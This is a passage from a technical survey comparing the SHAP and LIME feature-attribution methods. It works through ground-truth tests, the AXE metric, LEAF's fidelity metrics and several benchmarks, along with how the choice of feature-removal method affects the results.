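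For the four-feature model, r then gets 0 and the other features get 1/3 each. In the model with g and h, g gets all the credit. For the lender, income gets 0.667, and collateral and the guarantor get 0.167 each. SHAP gave the lender's features these same scores when it set every absent feature to 0, because 0 is the worst value for each. This choice doesn't work for every model, and *The Explanation Game* rejects fixed reference values as a general solution.

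Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using RBO with p = 0.5 and only the top five features. The average RBO ranged from 0.84 on iris, a dataset of flower measurements, to 0.00 on handwritten digits, depending on the dataset and whether they ranked SHAP's scores with or without their signs. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods. This is fair for the digits but too strong for iris, where random rankings of its four features would average only 0.4 to 0.5.

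The new scores aren't always exact either. For complex models, the software checks an explanation's validity on only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a counterexample that a solver would find.

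## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

SHAP's critics judge its scores by whether a feature appears in a minimal explanation, a standard its defenders reject. Some researchers have tried to avoid this dispute by using tasks whose right answer they already know. They either build the answer into the data or choose a model simple enough that they can see what each feature contributed. SHAP beat LIME in a 2021 test with answers built into the data and in a 2023 test with simple models, but LIME did far better than SHAP in a 2022 benchmark. The 2022 and 2023 results conflict mainly because the experimenters defined a feature's contribution differently.

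### Strings generated from a grammar

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, began with a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms and a random forest that sorted them into poisonous and edible. For 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, SHAP and LIME disagreed about the most important feature. Nothing in the dataset could show which method was right, so the researchers generated their own data from a formal grammar, a set of rewriting rules that produce strings of symbols. These are the rules in their example:

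| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| S (the start) | BB or NN |
| B | TT or YY |
| N | TY or YT |
| T | 11 or 00 |
| Y | 01 or 10 |

To produce 11000000, S becomes BB, both Bs become TT, and the four Ts become 11, 00, 00 and 00. (S, B and N can also disappear, which gives shorter strings.)

A string is positive if at least one rule that writes 0s and 1s applies more than a set number of times, here two. The string 11000000 is positive because the rule "T becomes 00" applies three times, and the six 0s it writes are the planted explanation. The string 11000110 is negative because no such rule applies more than once. Each symbol is a feature, and different features matter in different strings.

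Yalcin and colleagues call an explanation correct if every string in the dataset that has the explanation's symbols in the same places is positive. This is close to the solver tests' definition of validity, but it uses the true classes instead of the model's predictions.

They score an attribution by its k-accuracy, the share of its k highest-scoring symbols that belong to the planted explanation. If T is the set of top k places in the string and E is the planted set,

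$$k\text{-accuracy}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{k}$$

Here are three possible results for 11000000, where the planted explanation covers places 3 to 8:

| k | Top places | k-accuracy | Do these symbols guarantee a positive string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.83 | No, because 10100000 is negative |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1.00 | No, because 11000110 is negative |

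The k-accuracy metric measures whether the top symbols belong to the explanation, not whether they are enough to guarantee the class, so a perfect score doesn't require a complete explanation. In the second and third experiments below, k equaled the threshold for a positive string, so every planted explanation had more than k symbols.

### SHAP's lead and the effect of complexity

Yalcin and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees as the classifier and TreeSHAP as the SHAP algorithm. They scored explanations only for positive strings that the classifier had classified correctly, to keep its mistakes out of the results.

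| What the researchers varied | Other settings | SHAP's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size, from 1,000 to 5,000 strings | 40 rules, two symbols | 26% |
| Complexity, from 20 to 60, and string length, from 20 to 35 | Two symbols, 10,000 strings per dataset | 37% |
| Complexity, with four symbols instead of two | Strings of 25 symbols | 49% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these differences are in percentage points or relative. If LIME averaged 0.50, a 26% lead could put SHAP at 0.76 or at 0.63. Larger datasets improved both the classifier and SHAP's k-accuracy but hardly changed LIME's.

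Complexity here is the number of rules in the grammar, leaving out those that make a symbol disappear. The example grammar has a complexity of 10. Two grammars with different numbers of rules can produce the same strings, so this number describes how the researchers made the data and not necessarily how hard the data are to learn. Even so, it tracked performance closely. These are its correlations with the average results in the second experiment:

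| | 20 symbols | 25 symbols | 30 symbols | 35 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| LIME | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

Both methods got worse as complexity rose, and SHAP scored higher throughout. LIME's weaker correlations on long strings don't necessarily make it more robust, because a score that is already low can't fall as far. A random ranking scores well above zero on this test. On strings of 20 symbols, for example, a positive string uses some rule at least seven times, so the planted explanation covers at least seven of the 20 symbols. A random ranking therefore averages at least 35%.

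Yalcin and colleagues proved that the planted explanations are correct if the rules that write symbols all have different outputs of the same length, but their two-symbol strings of length 25 can't have met these conditions. Outputs of equal length would have to be one symbol long, or at least five. With one-symbol outputs, either 0 or 1 would appear at least 13 times, above the threshold of eight, so every string would be positive. With longer outputs, no rule could apply nine times, so every string would be negative. The same is true for strings of length 35. Many planted explanations may still have been correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

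### When the model takes another route

A more general weakness of planted answers is that a model can be accurate without using the planted features. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four features. Suppose the true class depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. A faithful explanation would then name C and D and be counted as wrong, as in the health-survey test, while one that named A and B would be scored as fully correct.

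The example grammar has a shortcut of this kind. Every eight-symbol string it produces has an even number of 1s, so the first seven symbols determine the last one. A model could ignore the last symbol and still classify every string correctly. A faithful explanation of its prediction for 11000000 would give that symbol no credit, so at least one of its top six symbols would be outside the planted explanation, and its k-accuracy couldn't exceed 0.83. A random forest is unlikely to learn this shortcut, but a grammar with 40 rules may contain easier ones.

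Scoring only the correctly classified strings doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier can also reach the right class through a shortcut. The results also suggest that k-accuracy partly measures the classifier. Averaged over the four string lengths, the correlation between k-accuracy and the classifier's performance was 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. A forest that had learned the classes poorly had probably learned less of the planted rule too, and no explanation method could have recovered the part it hadn't learned.

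This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it casts less doubt on SHAP's lead over LIME. Both methods explained the same forests, so a shortcut in a forest should usually have lowered both methods' scores. SHAP may still have had an advantage, because Yalcin and colleagues cite the 2018, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. Its attributions stay closer to patterns in the data, which helps it score well on a test with planted answers.

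Agarwal and colleagues designed the data generator SynthGauss to rule out such shortcuts. It creates well-separated clusters of points, with features that are independent within each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly picks which features influence the class and how strongly. Agarwal and colleagues give a theorem that any accurate model trained on these data will rely on the chosen features with the chosen strengths.

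The guarantee does not cover most real records, in which features such as age, income and education are related. The test may also penalize SHAP unfairly. A feature that has no influence inside a cluster can still help a model tell which cluster a point belongs to. If SHAP fills in absent features from the whole dataset, it could reasonably credit that feature, but the credit would not match the planted answer and would count as a mistake.

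### Using a model's coefficients as the answer

The other design avoids shortcuts by taking the right answer from the model itself. The simplest choice is a linear model, whose formula contains one coefficient per feature. Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several datasets and compared each method's scores with the coefficients. These are the average results over 1,000 test records from Adult and from HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit:

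| Dataset and measure | Random scores | SHAP | Gradient × input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, top features in common | 0.149 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.910 |
| HELOC, rank correlation | 0.002 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.946 |
| HELOC, prediction gap | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Adult, top features in common | 0.188 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.924 |
| Adult, rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.876 |
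| Adult, prediction gap | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.126 |

(The prediction gap is the change in the predicted probability after small random changes to the features with the highest scores. Higher is better on all three measures.)

LIME wins by a wide margin, and on HELOC SHAP shares barely more top features with the coefficients than random scores do. This would be a terrible result for SHAP if the coefficients were the right answer, but Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call them an inappropriate yardstick for both methods. A coefficient is the change in the output per unit of a feature. SHAP instead reports how much the feature's present value adds to the output compared with the average. For a linear model with coefficients β, the marginal version of SHAP gives

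$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income + 1 × savings, with both features rescaled to average zero. An applicant has an income of 0.1 and savings of 2. Ranking the features by coefficient puts income first. SHAP assigns 0.3 to income and 2 to savings, so it puts savings first. Both rankings are correct, because income has more influence per unit but savings contributed more to this applicant's score. LIME fits a slope, so it returns something close to the coefficients and passes a test that treats them as the right answer.

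The table supports this explanation. Gradient × input multiplies the model's slope by the feature's value, and its results are almost the same as SHAP's in five of the six rows. The plain gradient, which is the slope alone, scores a perfect 1.000 on both HELOC comparisons with the coefficients. SHAP's low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it computed its own quantity correctly.

The prediction gap is biased towards LIME, even though it queries the model and ignores the coefficients. In a linear model, adding random noise to a feature changes the output by an amount that depends on the coefficient, whatever the feature's original value. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) show more generally that a metric based on random changes around the input rewards methods that use a similar neighbourhood, and that the prediction gap is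 nearly interchangeable with LIME's own objective. The prediction gap also favoured LIME on average when Agarwal and colleagues included neural networks, but the same bias applies there.

Riccardo Guidotti's *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021) also uses slopes as the right answer. For data generated from a formula, Guidotti finds the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the input and takes the formula's slopes there. Carmichael and Scheirer class this as an inexact check because a slope is only a proxy for a feature's contribution.

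### Additive models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer instead worked out the contributions exactly. Their models add up separate terms:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j\bigl(x_{D_j}\bigr)$$

Each term uses only the features in the set D, and its value is its contribution to the output. A term can be as complicated as the experimenters like and can combine several features in a way that no sum could reproduce.

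SHAP and LIME give each feature a score, but a term may involve several features, so scores and terms don't always match one to one. The researchers' algorithm, MatchEffects, links every term to every score that shares a feature with it. Terms and scores connected by a chain of links form one group, and the test compares the terms' total with the scores' total in each group.

If the features are independent and average zero, the terms of F = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ contribute 2 and 6 at the input (1, 2, 3). The first term matches the score for x₁, and the second matches the combined score for x₂ and x₃.

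| | x₁ | x₂ and x₃ together |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the model | 2 | 6 |
| SHAP | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| LIME, very small neighbourhood | 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Before comparing the two methods, Carmichael and Scheirer convert their scores to the same scale. They add the average contribution back to SHAP's totals. For LIME, they undo the rescaling of the features and multiply each slope by the feature's value. In this example, LIME's slopes of 2, 3 and 2 become 2, 6 and 6.

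The error is the cosine distance between the list of true contributions, c, and the explained ones, e:

$$d(c,e)=1-\frac{c\cdot e}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

It is 0 if the lists have the same proportions, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. These are the averages on real datasets, where SHAP means KernelSHAP:

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
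| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| HELOC | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

(The additive curves are generalized additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each feature or small group of features. The neural networks have the same additive structure, with a small network in place of each curve.)

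SHAP does best in every row, usually by a factor of more than 50. HELOC is also one of the datasets on which SHAP barely beat random scores in the coefficient test, though that test used different models.

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas with up to 1,024 features and with terms that combined up to three features. SHAP again came closest to the true contributions, but every method's error grew as they added features and interactions. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It typically failed because it changed a feature to a value for which the formula had no valid output, such as one that required the logarithm of a negative number. As the number of features rose, the formulas LIME could still explain were the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve.

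### A test that suits SHAP

SHAP's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because exact Shapley values always pass this test. A feature's Shapley value for a sum is the total of its Shapley values for the terms, and it is zero for any term that doesn't use the feature. So when absent features are filled in independently of the known ones, the scores in each group must add up to the group's contribution minus its average, which the researchers then add back. Any remaining error must come from the calculation, most likely from sampling too few combinations or estimating the averages badly. This fits the larger error on the digits, which had 120 pixels.

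The test doesn't check how SHAP divides the credit inside a group. In the model from the previous section whose output can't change while g stays at 1, SHAP gave g a score of 0 and h a score of 0.25. Those two features would form one group, and the explanation that critics consider badly misleading would get a perfect score because the group's total of 0.25 equals the model's output (1) minus its average output (0.75).

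Large groups make the test too easy, so Carmichael and Scheirer report how closely the terms match the individual scores. A value of 1 means that each term has its own score. The value for both SHAP and LIME was about 0.97 on the house prices and COMPAS, 0.66 on HELOC and 0.50 on the digits, where each term combined two pixels. The COMPAS and house-price results are therefore the most informative about single features.

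The conversion causes a problem for LIME. In the small example, LIME fits a line that is as accurate as a line can be at that input and gives the correct output of 8, with contributions of 2, 6 and 6 and a constant of −6. The conversion assigns the constant to no feature, so x₂ and x₃ appear to contribute twice as much as they should. A user who wanted to know how the output would respond to a small change could get the right answer from LIME's slopes.

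Some of LIME's errors have other causes. In the neural network for house prices, one feature was based on the share of African Americans in a town's population. SHAP followed the feature's changing effect closely, with a typical error of 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions. LIME's error was 3.04 times that range because it captured the average contribution but not how it varied between towns. An auditor using LIME could have overlooked how race affected the predictions. In its worst explanation of the additive-curve model, LIME also gave several features' contributions the wrong sign.

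Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explanation method that fails on these simple models shouldn't inspire confidence on more complicated ones. This is a fair warning about LIME's default settings, but success on simple models doesn't show that a method will work on complicated ones. Typical neural networks have many more interactions between features than these models, and the test provides the least evidence about SHAP when features interact.

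### Evaluating explanations without a right answer

Rawal and colleagues argue for giving up on known answers, partly because real models don't come with any. They propose that a measure of explanation quality should meet three conditions:

1. It shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for different inputs.
2. It shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for different models.
3. It shouldn't depend on what the model does with inputs unlike the real data.

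Comparing scores with coefficients fails the first condition, since the coefficients are the same for everyone. According to Rawal and colleagues, it also fails the second. Suppose a model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. An attribution that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets a perfect result on every agreement measure. It would get the same result if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, even though the features' relative importance is very different in each case. The prediction gap fails the third condition because it changes features at random, which can create impossible records.

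These are good objections to the coefficient test, but the first two don't apply to the additive-model test. The true contributions in that test change with both the input and the model, and the test compares their sizes as well as their order. Its main limitation is that it works only on models with a suitable structure.

The alternative from Rawal and colleagues is called AXE. It treats a good explanation as one that names the features most useful for predicting the model's output, an idea they take from studies of how people use explanations. For each input, AXE works as follows:

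1. Take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for those records to guess its prediction for the input.
4. Check the guess against the model's actual prediction.

The final score is the share of correct guesses. To avoid choosing a single number of features, n, researchers can repeat the procedure for every possible n and combine the results.

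One example has two features and four clusters of points, centred on (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2). The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive and ignores the second. If an explanation for the point (2,2) ranks the first feature highest, AXE takes the point's neighbours from the two clusters on the right, which both have an output of 1, and gives the explanation a score of about 1. If the explanation ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, only one of which has an output of 1, and the score is about 0.5.

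Rawal and colleagues also scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using the top four features and five neighbours. SHAP got 1.0 and LIME 0.6. Presumably, all five of SHAP's neighbours had the same prediction as the patient, compared with three of LIME's. A majority vote would have given the right answer in both cases, and a difference of two neighbours for one patient is no basis for preferring SHAP.

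The main test of AXE used ten models built to hide discrimination. Each model based its decisions on a protected feature such as sex or race, but other researchers had designed it so that SHAP or LIME would attribute them to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote correct explanations that named the protected feature and false ones that named the harmless feature, then checked which ones each metric scored as better. AXE scored the correct explanations as better for all ten models. The prediction gap for important features failed to do so for three models, and a similar measure for unimportant features failed for seven. On one German credit model, AXE scored the correct explanations 1.00 and the false ones 0.68, while the prediction gap for important features was larger for the false explanations (0.148) than for the correct ones (0.032).

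This is good evidence that AXE can detect a kind of deception that the prediction gap misses. The test also has a known answer, since the researchers could identify the honest explanations only because they knew which feature each model used.

AXE can't distinguish between features that are exact copies of each other. Suppose the model that relies on C and D is given data in which they are copies of A and B. An explanation that names C and D gets full credit under AXE if they predict the output well, which corrects the unfair verdict of the planted-answer test. But A and B pick out exactly the same neighbours, so an explanation that names them gets the same score even though the model uses neither. If A were a person's race and C a postcode that matched it perfectly, an auditor couldn't use AXE to find out which of the two the model had used.

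## Fidelity and brevity: the LEAF framework and later benchmarks

Most studies that compare SHAP and LIME measure correctness by fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, rather than with a logic solver or a known answer. They treat the number of features as a guide to redundancy. LIME usually scores higher when the test checks a simple model's fidelity near the input. SHAP often scores higher when the test removes features and measures the change in the output, but neither test can show that a feature is redundant.

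### LEAF's five metrics

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a software framework that scores SHAP and LIME on the same five metrics. It treats every explanation as a linear model g with one slope per feature. LIME already provides these slopes. For SHAP, LEAF divides each score by the distance between the feature's value and its background value:

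$$w_i=\frac{\phi_i}{x_i-\mu_i}$$

LIME's slope describes the model around the input, while SHAP's describes the average change from the background to the input. If the model's output curves in between, the two slopes can differ a lot even when both are accurate.

Conciseness is the number of features, K, that an explanation keeps. LIME already limits its explanations to a chosen K. For SHAP, LEAF keeps only the K largest scores.

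Local fidelity measures how often g and the model agree near the input. LEAF draws random points around the input, with a spread taken from the training data, and compares the classes that g and the model give them. The score is F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of points that both g and the model classify as positive, FP the number that only g classifies as positive, and FN the number that only the model does.

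Local concordance looks only at the input itself. With f(x) standing for the model's predicted probability, it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-|f(x)-g(x)|\bigr)$$

where g uses only the K features that the explanation keeps.

Reiteration similarity measures whether repeated runs choose the same features. For two runs that choose the sets Φ and Φ′, LEAF divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either, and then averages over all pairs of runs:

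$$J=\frac{|\Phi\cap\Phi'|}{|\Phi\cup\Phi'|}$$

Prescriptivity tests the explanation as advice on how to change the decision. LEAF finds x′, the nearest point at which g gives 0.5, and checks whether the model's own output there is also close to 0.5:

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|f(x')-0.5|}{0.5}\right)$$

In one example, a neural network gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. SHAP's top three features lead to a new point where, among other changes, systolic blood pressure falls from 235 to 125.5. The network's score there is about 0.49, so prescriptivity is 0.98. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because the advice worked well. They also warn that flipping the network's prediction doesn't mean the patient would get better.

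Local fidelity, local concordance and prescriptivity relate to correctness, though none of them checks for a guarantee. Only conciseness relates to redundancy, and it measures just length. Reiteration similarity measures stability instead. If one run returned {a,b} for the lender and the next returned {a,c}, the similarity would be 1/3, although both explanations are minimal.

### What the metrics miss

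In the lender example, a logically incorrect explanation and a minimal one get the same local fidelity score. Suppose that LIME weights all eight inputs equally. If it may keep only income, its explanation is {a}, which is incorrect. Its line is 0.75a, which approves the four possible applicants with an income, three of them correctly. Local fidelity over the eight inputs is 0.86. If LIME may also keep collateral, its explanation is {a,b}, which is minimal. The line becomes −0.125 + 0.75a + 0.25b, which approves the same four applicants and therefore gets the same score.

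Local concordance does change with the number of features, but it prefers the wrong explanation:

| Features kept | Logical verdict | SHAP's concordance | LIME's concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Redundant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a, b | Minimal | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| a | Incorrect | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The redundant explanation scores best for both methods. SHAP's feature scores add up to the prediction, so dropping any feature with a non-zero score changes the total, even if the prediction doesn't need that feature. A researcher who chose K by maximising concordance would get the longest explanation.

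### How SHAP and LIME scored

Amparore and colleagues work through one prediction in detail. A random forest of 50 trees uses ten features, mostly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine, and it gives this person a probability of 0.72. The researchers asked for four features, gave each method 5,000 samples, and repeated each explanation 50 times:

| Metric | LIME | SHAP |
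|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |

SHAP's top four features add up to 0.67 instead of 0.72, which accounts for its concordance of 0.949. Unlike LIME, SHAP returned the same four features every time. It also had better prescriptivity, although its local fidelity was half of LIME's. The researchers conclude that local fidelity doesn't measure how useful an explanation is as advice. They also warn that local fidelity may favour LIME, because LIME fits its line by minimising error over the same kind of neighbourhood.

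The full test covered four datasets, with 10, 15, 30 and 279 features, and six kinds of classifier. The researchers explained 100 records for each combination and presented the results mainly as plots. On the ten-feature caffeine data, SHAP's concordance rose with K for every classifier. LIME's stayed low for the nearest-neighbour model, the neural network and the support vector machine, even when it could use more features. Both methods had very poor local fidelity on the neural network and the support vector machine, and extra features barely helped. Prescriptivity was high only for the linear and logistic models, though SHAP also did moderately well on the random forest.

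Three of the faults they report were unexpected, given what the methods are supposed to do:

1. SHAP loses local accuracy when users shorten the explanation.
2. SHAP isn't always stable. By default, KernelSHAP evaluates at most 2F + 2,048 subsets of F features, so with more than 11 features it has to sample. On the three larger datasets its explanations varied between runs and its concordance was limited.
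3. An explanation can support the wrong class. In the caffeine example, LIME's output is off by 0.22 on average, which is the whole distance between the model's 0.72 and the 0.5 boundary.

Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP's advantage holds in practice only for datasets with few features. That is fair for KernelSHAP, the only SHAP algorithm they tested. The first fault would also affect TreeSHAP, but the second wouldn't affect it in the same way because TreeSHAP doesn't sample subsets.

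### One set of explanations, two winners

In 2022, Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, compared KernelSHAP and LIME on three familiar datasets. They trained a logistic regression model and two kinds of boosted trees on each, and explained 50 records per model. These are the averages over the three models:

| Dataset | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: SHAP | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP |
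|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| german | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| compas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Fidelity here is the share of cases in which a simple model built from the explanation predicts the same class as the original model. Faithfulness is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the features' importance scores and the effect on the model of removing those features in order of importance. LIME had higher fidelity on all nine models, and SHAP had higher faithfulness on eight.

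The fidelity comparison is unequal. LIME comes with its own simple model, which the benchmark tests on the same points LIME used to fit it. SHAP has no such model, so the researchers built one from its scores, and the paper describes it only as very simple. A low fidelity score for SHAP could come from that model rather than from SHAP itself. The faithfulness scores are computed the same way for both methods, but they vary greatly from record to record, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6. Neither method does well in absolute terms.

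A method can also have high fidelity and do badly on the logical test. LIME's fidelity was 0.98 on adult with XGBoost, but in the five-dataset test, 61% of its explanations of another XGBoost model on adult were incorrect. These results don't conflict, because a linear model can match nearly all the nearby points while its top features still fail on one distant input.

The choice of model can reverse the ranking too. A 2023 study of tabular data used 14 datasets and 35 transparent models, whose important features can be read directly from the model. The researchers kept the features with scores in the top 5% of the range and measured precision, the share of these features that were important. On the seven classification datasets, SHAP's precision averaged 0.99 on decision trees and LIME's 0.90. LIME led by 0.81 to 0.59 on logistic regression, while SHAP led by 0.79 to 0.45 on naive Bayes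 models, which multiply probabilities for each feature. The study took the coefficients as the right answer for logistic regression, so that result has the same weakness as the coefficient test.

Recall, the share of the important features that the explanation included, was often much lower than precision. On the adult decision tree, recall was 0.15 for LIME and 0.19 for SHAP, while precision was 0.95 and 1.00. The strict 5% cut-off probably explains much of this, because it keeps only features that score nearly as high as the top one. An explanation can therefore be accurate about one feature and leave out most of the other important ones.

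### ProfileXAI and the cost of a longer explanation

Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *ProfileXAI*, measured both the fidelity and the length of explanations. Their system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor on a prediction, picks one of the explanations, and has a language model rewrite it for a particular kind of reader. They tested it on 100 records from each of two medical datasets, using a neural network for heart disease (13 features) and a random forest for thyroid cancer recurrence (16 features).

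| Measure (lower is better) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, heart disease | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Infidelity, thyroid cancer | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Effective complexity, heart disease | 4.2 features | 8.6 features |
| Effective complexity, thyroid cancer | 5.2 features | 7.6 features |

Corrales and colleagues report high fidelity for both methods but judge that LIME offers the best balance, because SHAP needs about eight features and is less stable when the input changes slightly. SHAP got slightly higher satisfaction ratings (3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 for LIME), but the ratings came from a language model simulating users.

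The heart-disease gap in infidelity is too small to matter, since the standard deviations are about 0.4. The thyroid gap is clearer, but its meaning depends on the perturbation. In its usual form, infidelity compares the change that the explanation predicts with the change in the model's output:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the attribution. For the lender whose score is 3 × income + 1 × savings, and the applicant with savings of 2 where the average is zero, LIME gives savings a slope of 1 and SHAP gives it a score of 2. If the test lowers savings by 1, the output falls by 1, which matches LIME's slope but not SHAP's score of 2. If the test instead resets savings to the average and counts that as one feature removed, the output falls by 2, so SHAP is exact and LIME is off by 1. Corrales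 and colleagues say they adapted the metric, but they don't specify the perturbation.

A good measure of correctness should also give the true explanation the best score, and infidelity doesn't always do so. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) tests this on 100 text documents, using two models whose true explanations are known. The true explanation scored between LIME and SHAP for logistic regression, and slightly worse than both for an additive model.

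### Why a short explanation can be redundant

Corrales and colleagues describe effective complexity as the number of features needed to alter the prediction. This number may rise because a method ranks an important feature low, rather than because the prediction depends on many features, so it is not a measure of redundancy either.

The averages also hide how much the explanations varied. On the heart-disease data, the standard deviation was 5.2 features for LIME and 5.6 for SHAP, close to the largest possible for counts that can't exceed 13. Many explanations must therefore have needed very few features while others needed nearly all 13, so few of SHAP's explanations were near its average of about eight.

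Even an accurate count of features doesn't show whether each one is necessary. The lender's {a,b,c} is short but redundant, and so is {milk, hair} as an explanation of why a bear is a mammal. If a lender approves an applicant only when nine separate conditions hold, an explanation that names all nine is minimal, because breaking any one of them would change the decision. Real cases can be similar. XPlainer's minimal explanations on the german dataset averaged nine features.

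Cutting that nine-feature explanation to three features would make it easier to read but incorrect. Redundancy, unlike brevity, depends on the model as well as the explanation. Proving that a feature is redundant requires dropping it and checking that the guarantee still holds, as the solver-based tests do. The ProfileXAI results therefore can't show whether SHAP's eight features include several unnecessary ones or LIME's four or five leave out something essential.

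*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares ways of scoring the columns of relational databases, notes that fidelity measures how useful a set of features is for prediction, not exactly which features it contains. Two sets can therefore score equally well even if one includes a redundant feature. For the bear, {milk} and {milk, hair} would both reproduce the prediction perfectly.

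### What it means to remove a feature

Many fidelity tests remove the top features and measure how far the output falls. As with SHAP's absent features, the researcher has to choose what to put in their place. This choice can reverse a ranking, as the original lender shows. Suppose that most of its applicants have a steady income but neither collateral nor a guarantor. One explanation of the approval ranks income first and collateral second. Another ranks collateral first and the guarantor second. The table gives the fall in the output after deleting the top one or two features:

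| Replacement value | Features deleted | Income, then collateral | Collateral, then guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most common value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common value | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first explanation scores better when one feature is deleted and replaced with zero. The second scores better when two features are deleted and replaced with their most common values, because the applicant's income already equals the most common value and so doesn't change. The other two settings produce ties.

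Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found a similar dependence across 32 real datasets. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation, a simple method that replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. One of their metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, compares the scores with the changes that follow when the test perturbs the features. Another, Selectivity, replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The figures below cover records that all the models classified correctly, averaged over ten bands of model performance:

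| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

KernelSHAP scores better than LIME on Faithfulness Estimate in all ten bands, and in nine of the ten for records that every model got wrong. The two methods score almost the same on Selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suggest that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the metric use similar perturbations. This may also help KernelSHAP, which replaces features with baseline values, whereas LIME added random noise in this experiment.

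LIME's settings may have hurt its results as well. Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow neighbourhood for LIME, and they think its sensitivity to that choice probably explains its unstable results. Both methods had only 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets averaged about 93 features and one had 1,776. The scores may therefore reflect the small number of samples more than the methods themselves.

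The number of deleted features matters in real data too. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity after removing between 3 and 82 features. On a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 with three features removed, but with 82 removed, LIME scored 0.734 and SHAP 0.735. At that point both methods had presumably removed almost the same features, so their rankings hardly mattered. On an XGBoost classifier, both scored about 0.62 however many features were removed.

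Images have the same problem. Naretto and colleagues replaced important pixels with black ones and measured the remaining accuracy, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, two versions of SHAP scored 0.18 and 0.19, much better than LIME's 0.39. On ImageNet, a collection of larger colour photographs, LIME scored 0.051 and the SHAP versions 0.056 and 0.098. They acknowledge that black may not represent missing information. The digits are white on black, so blacking out the background changes nothing.

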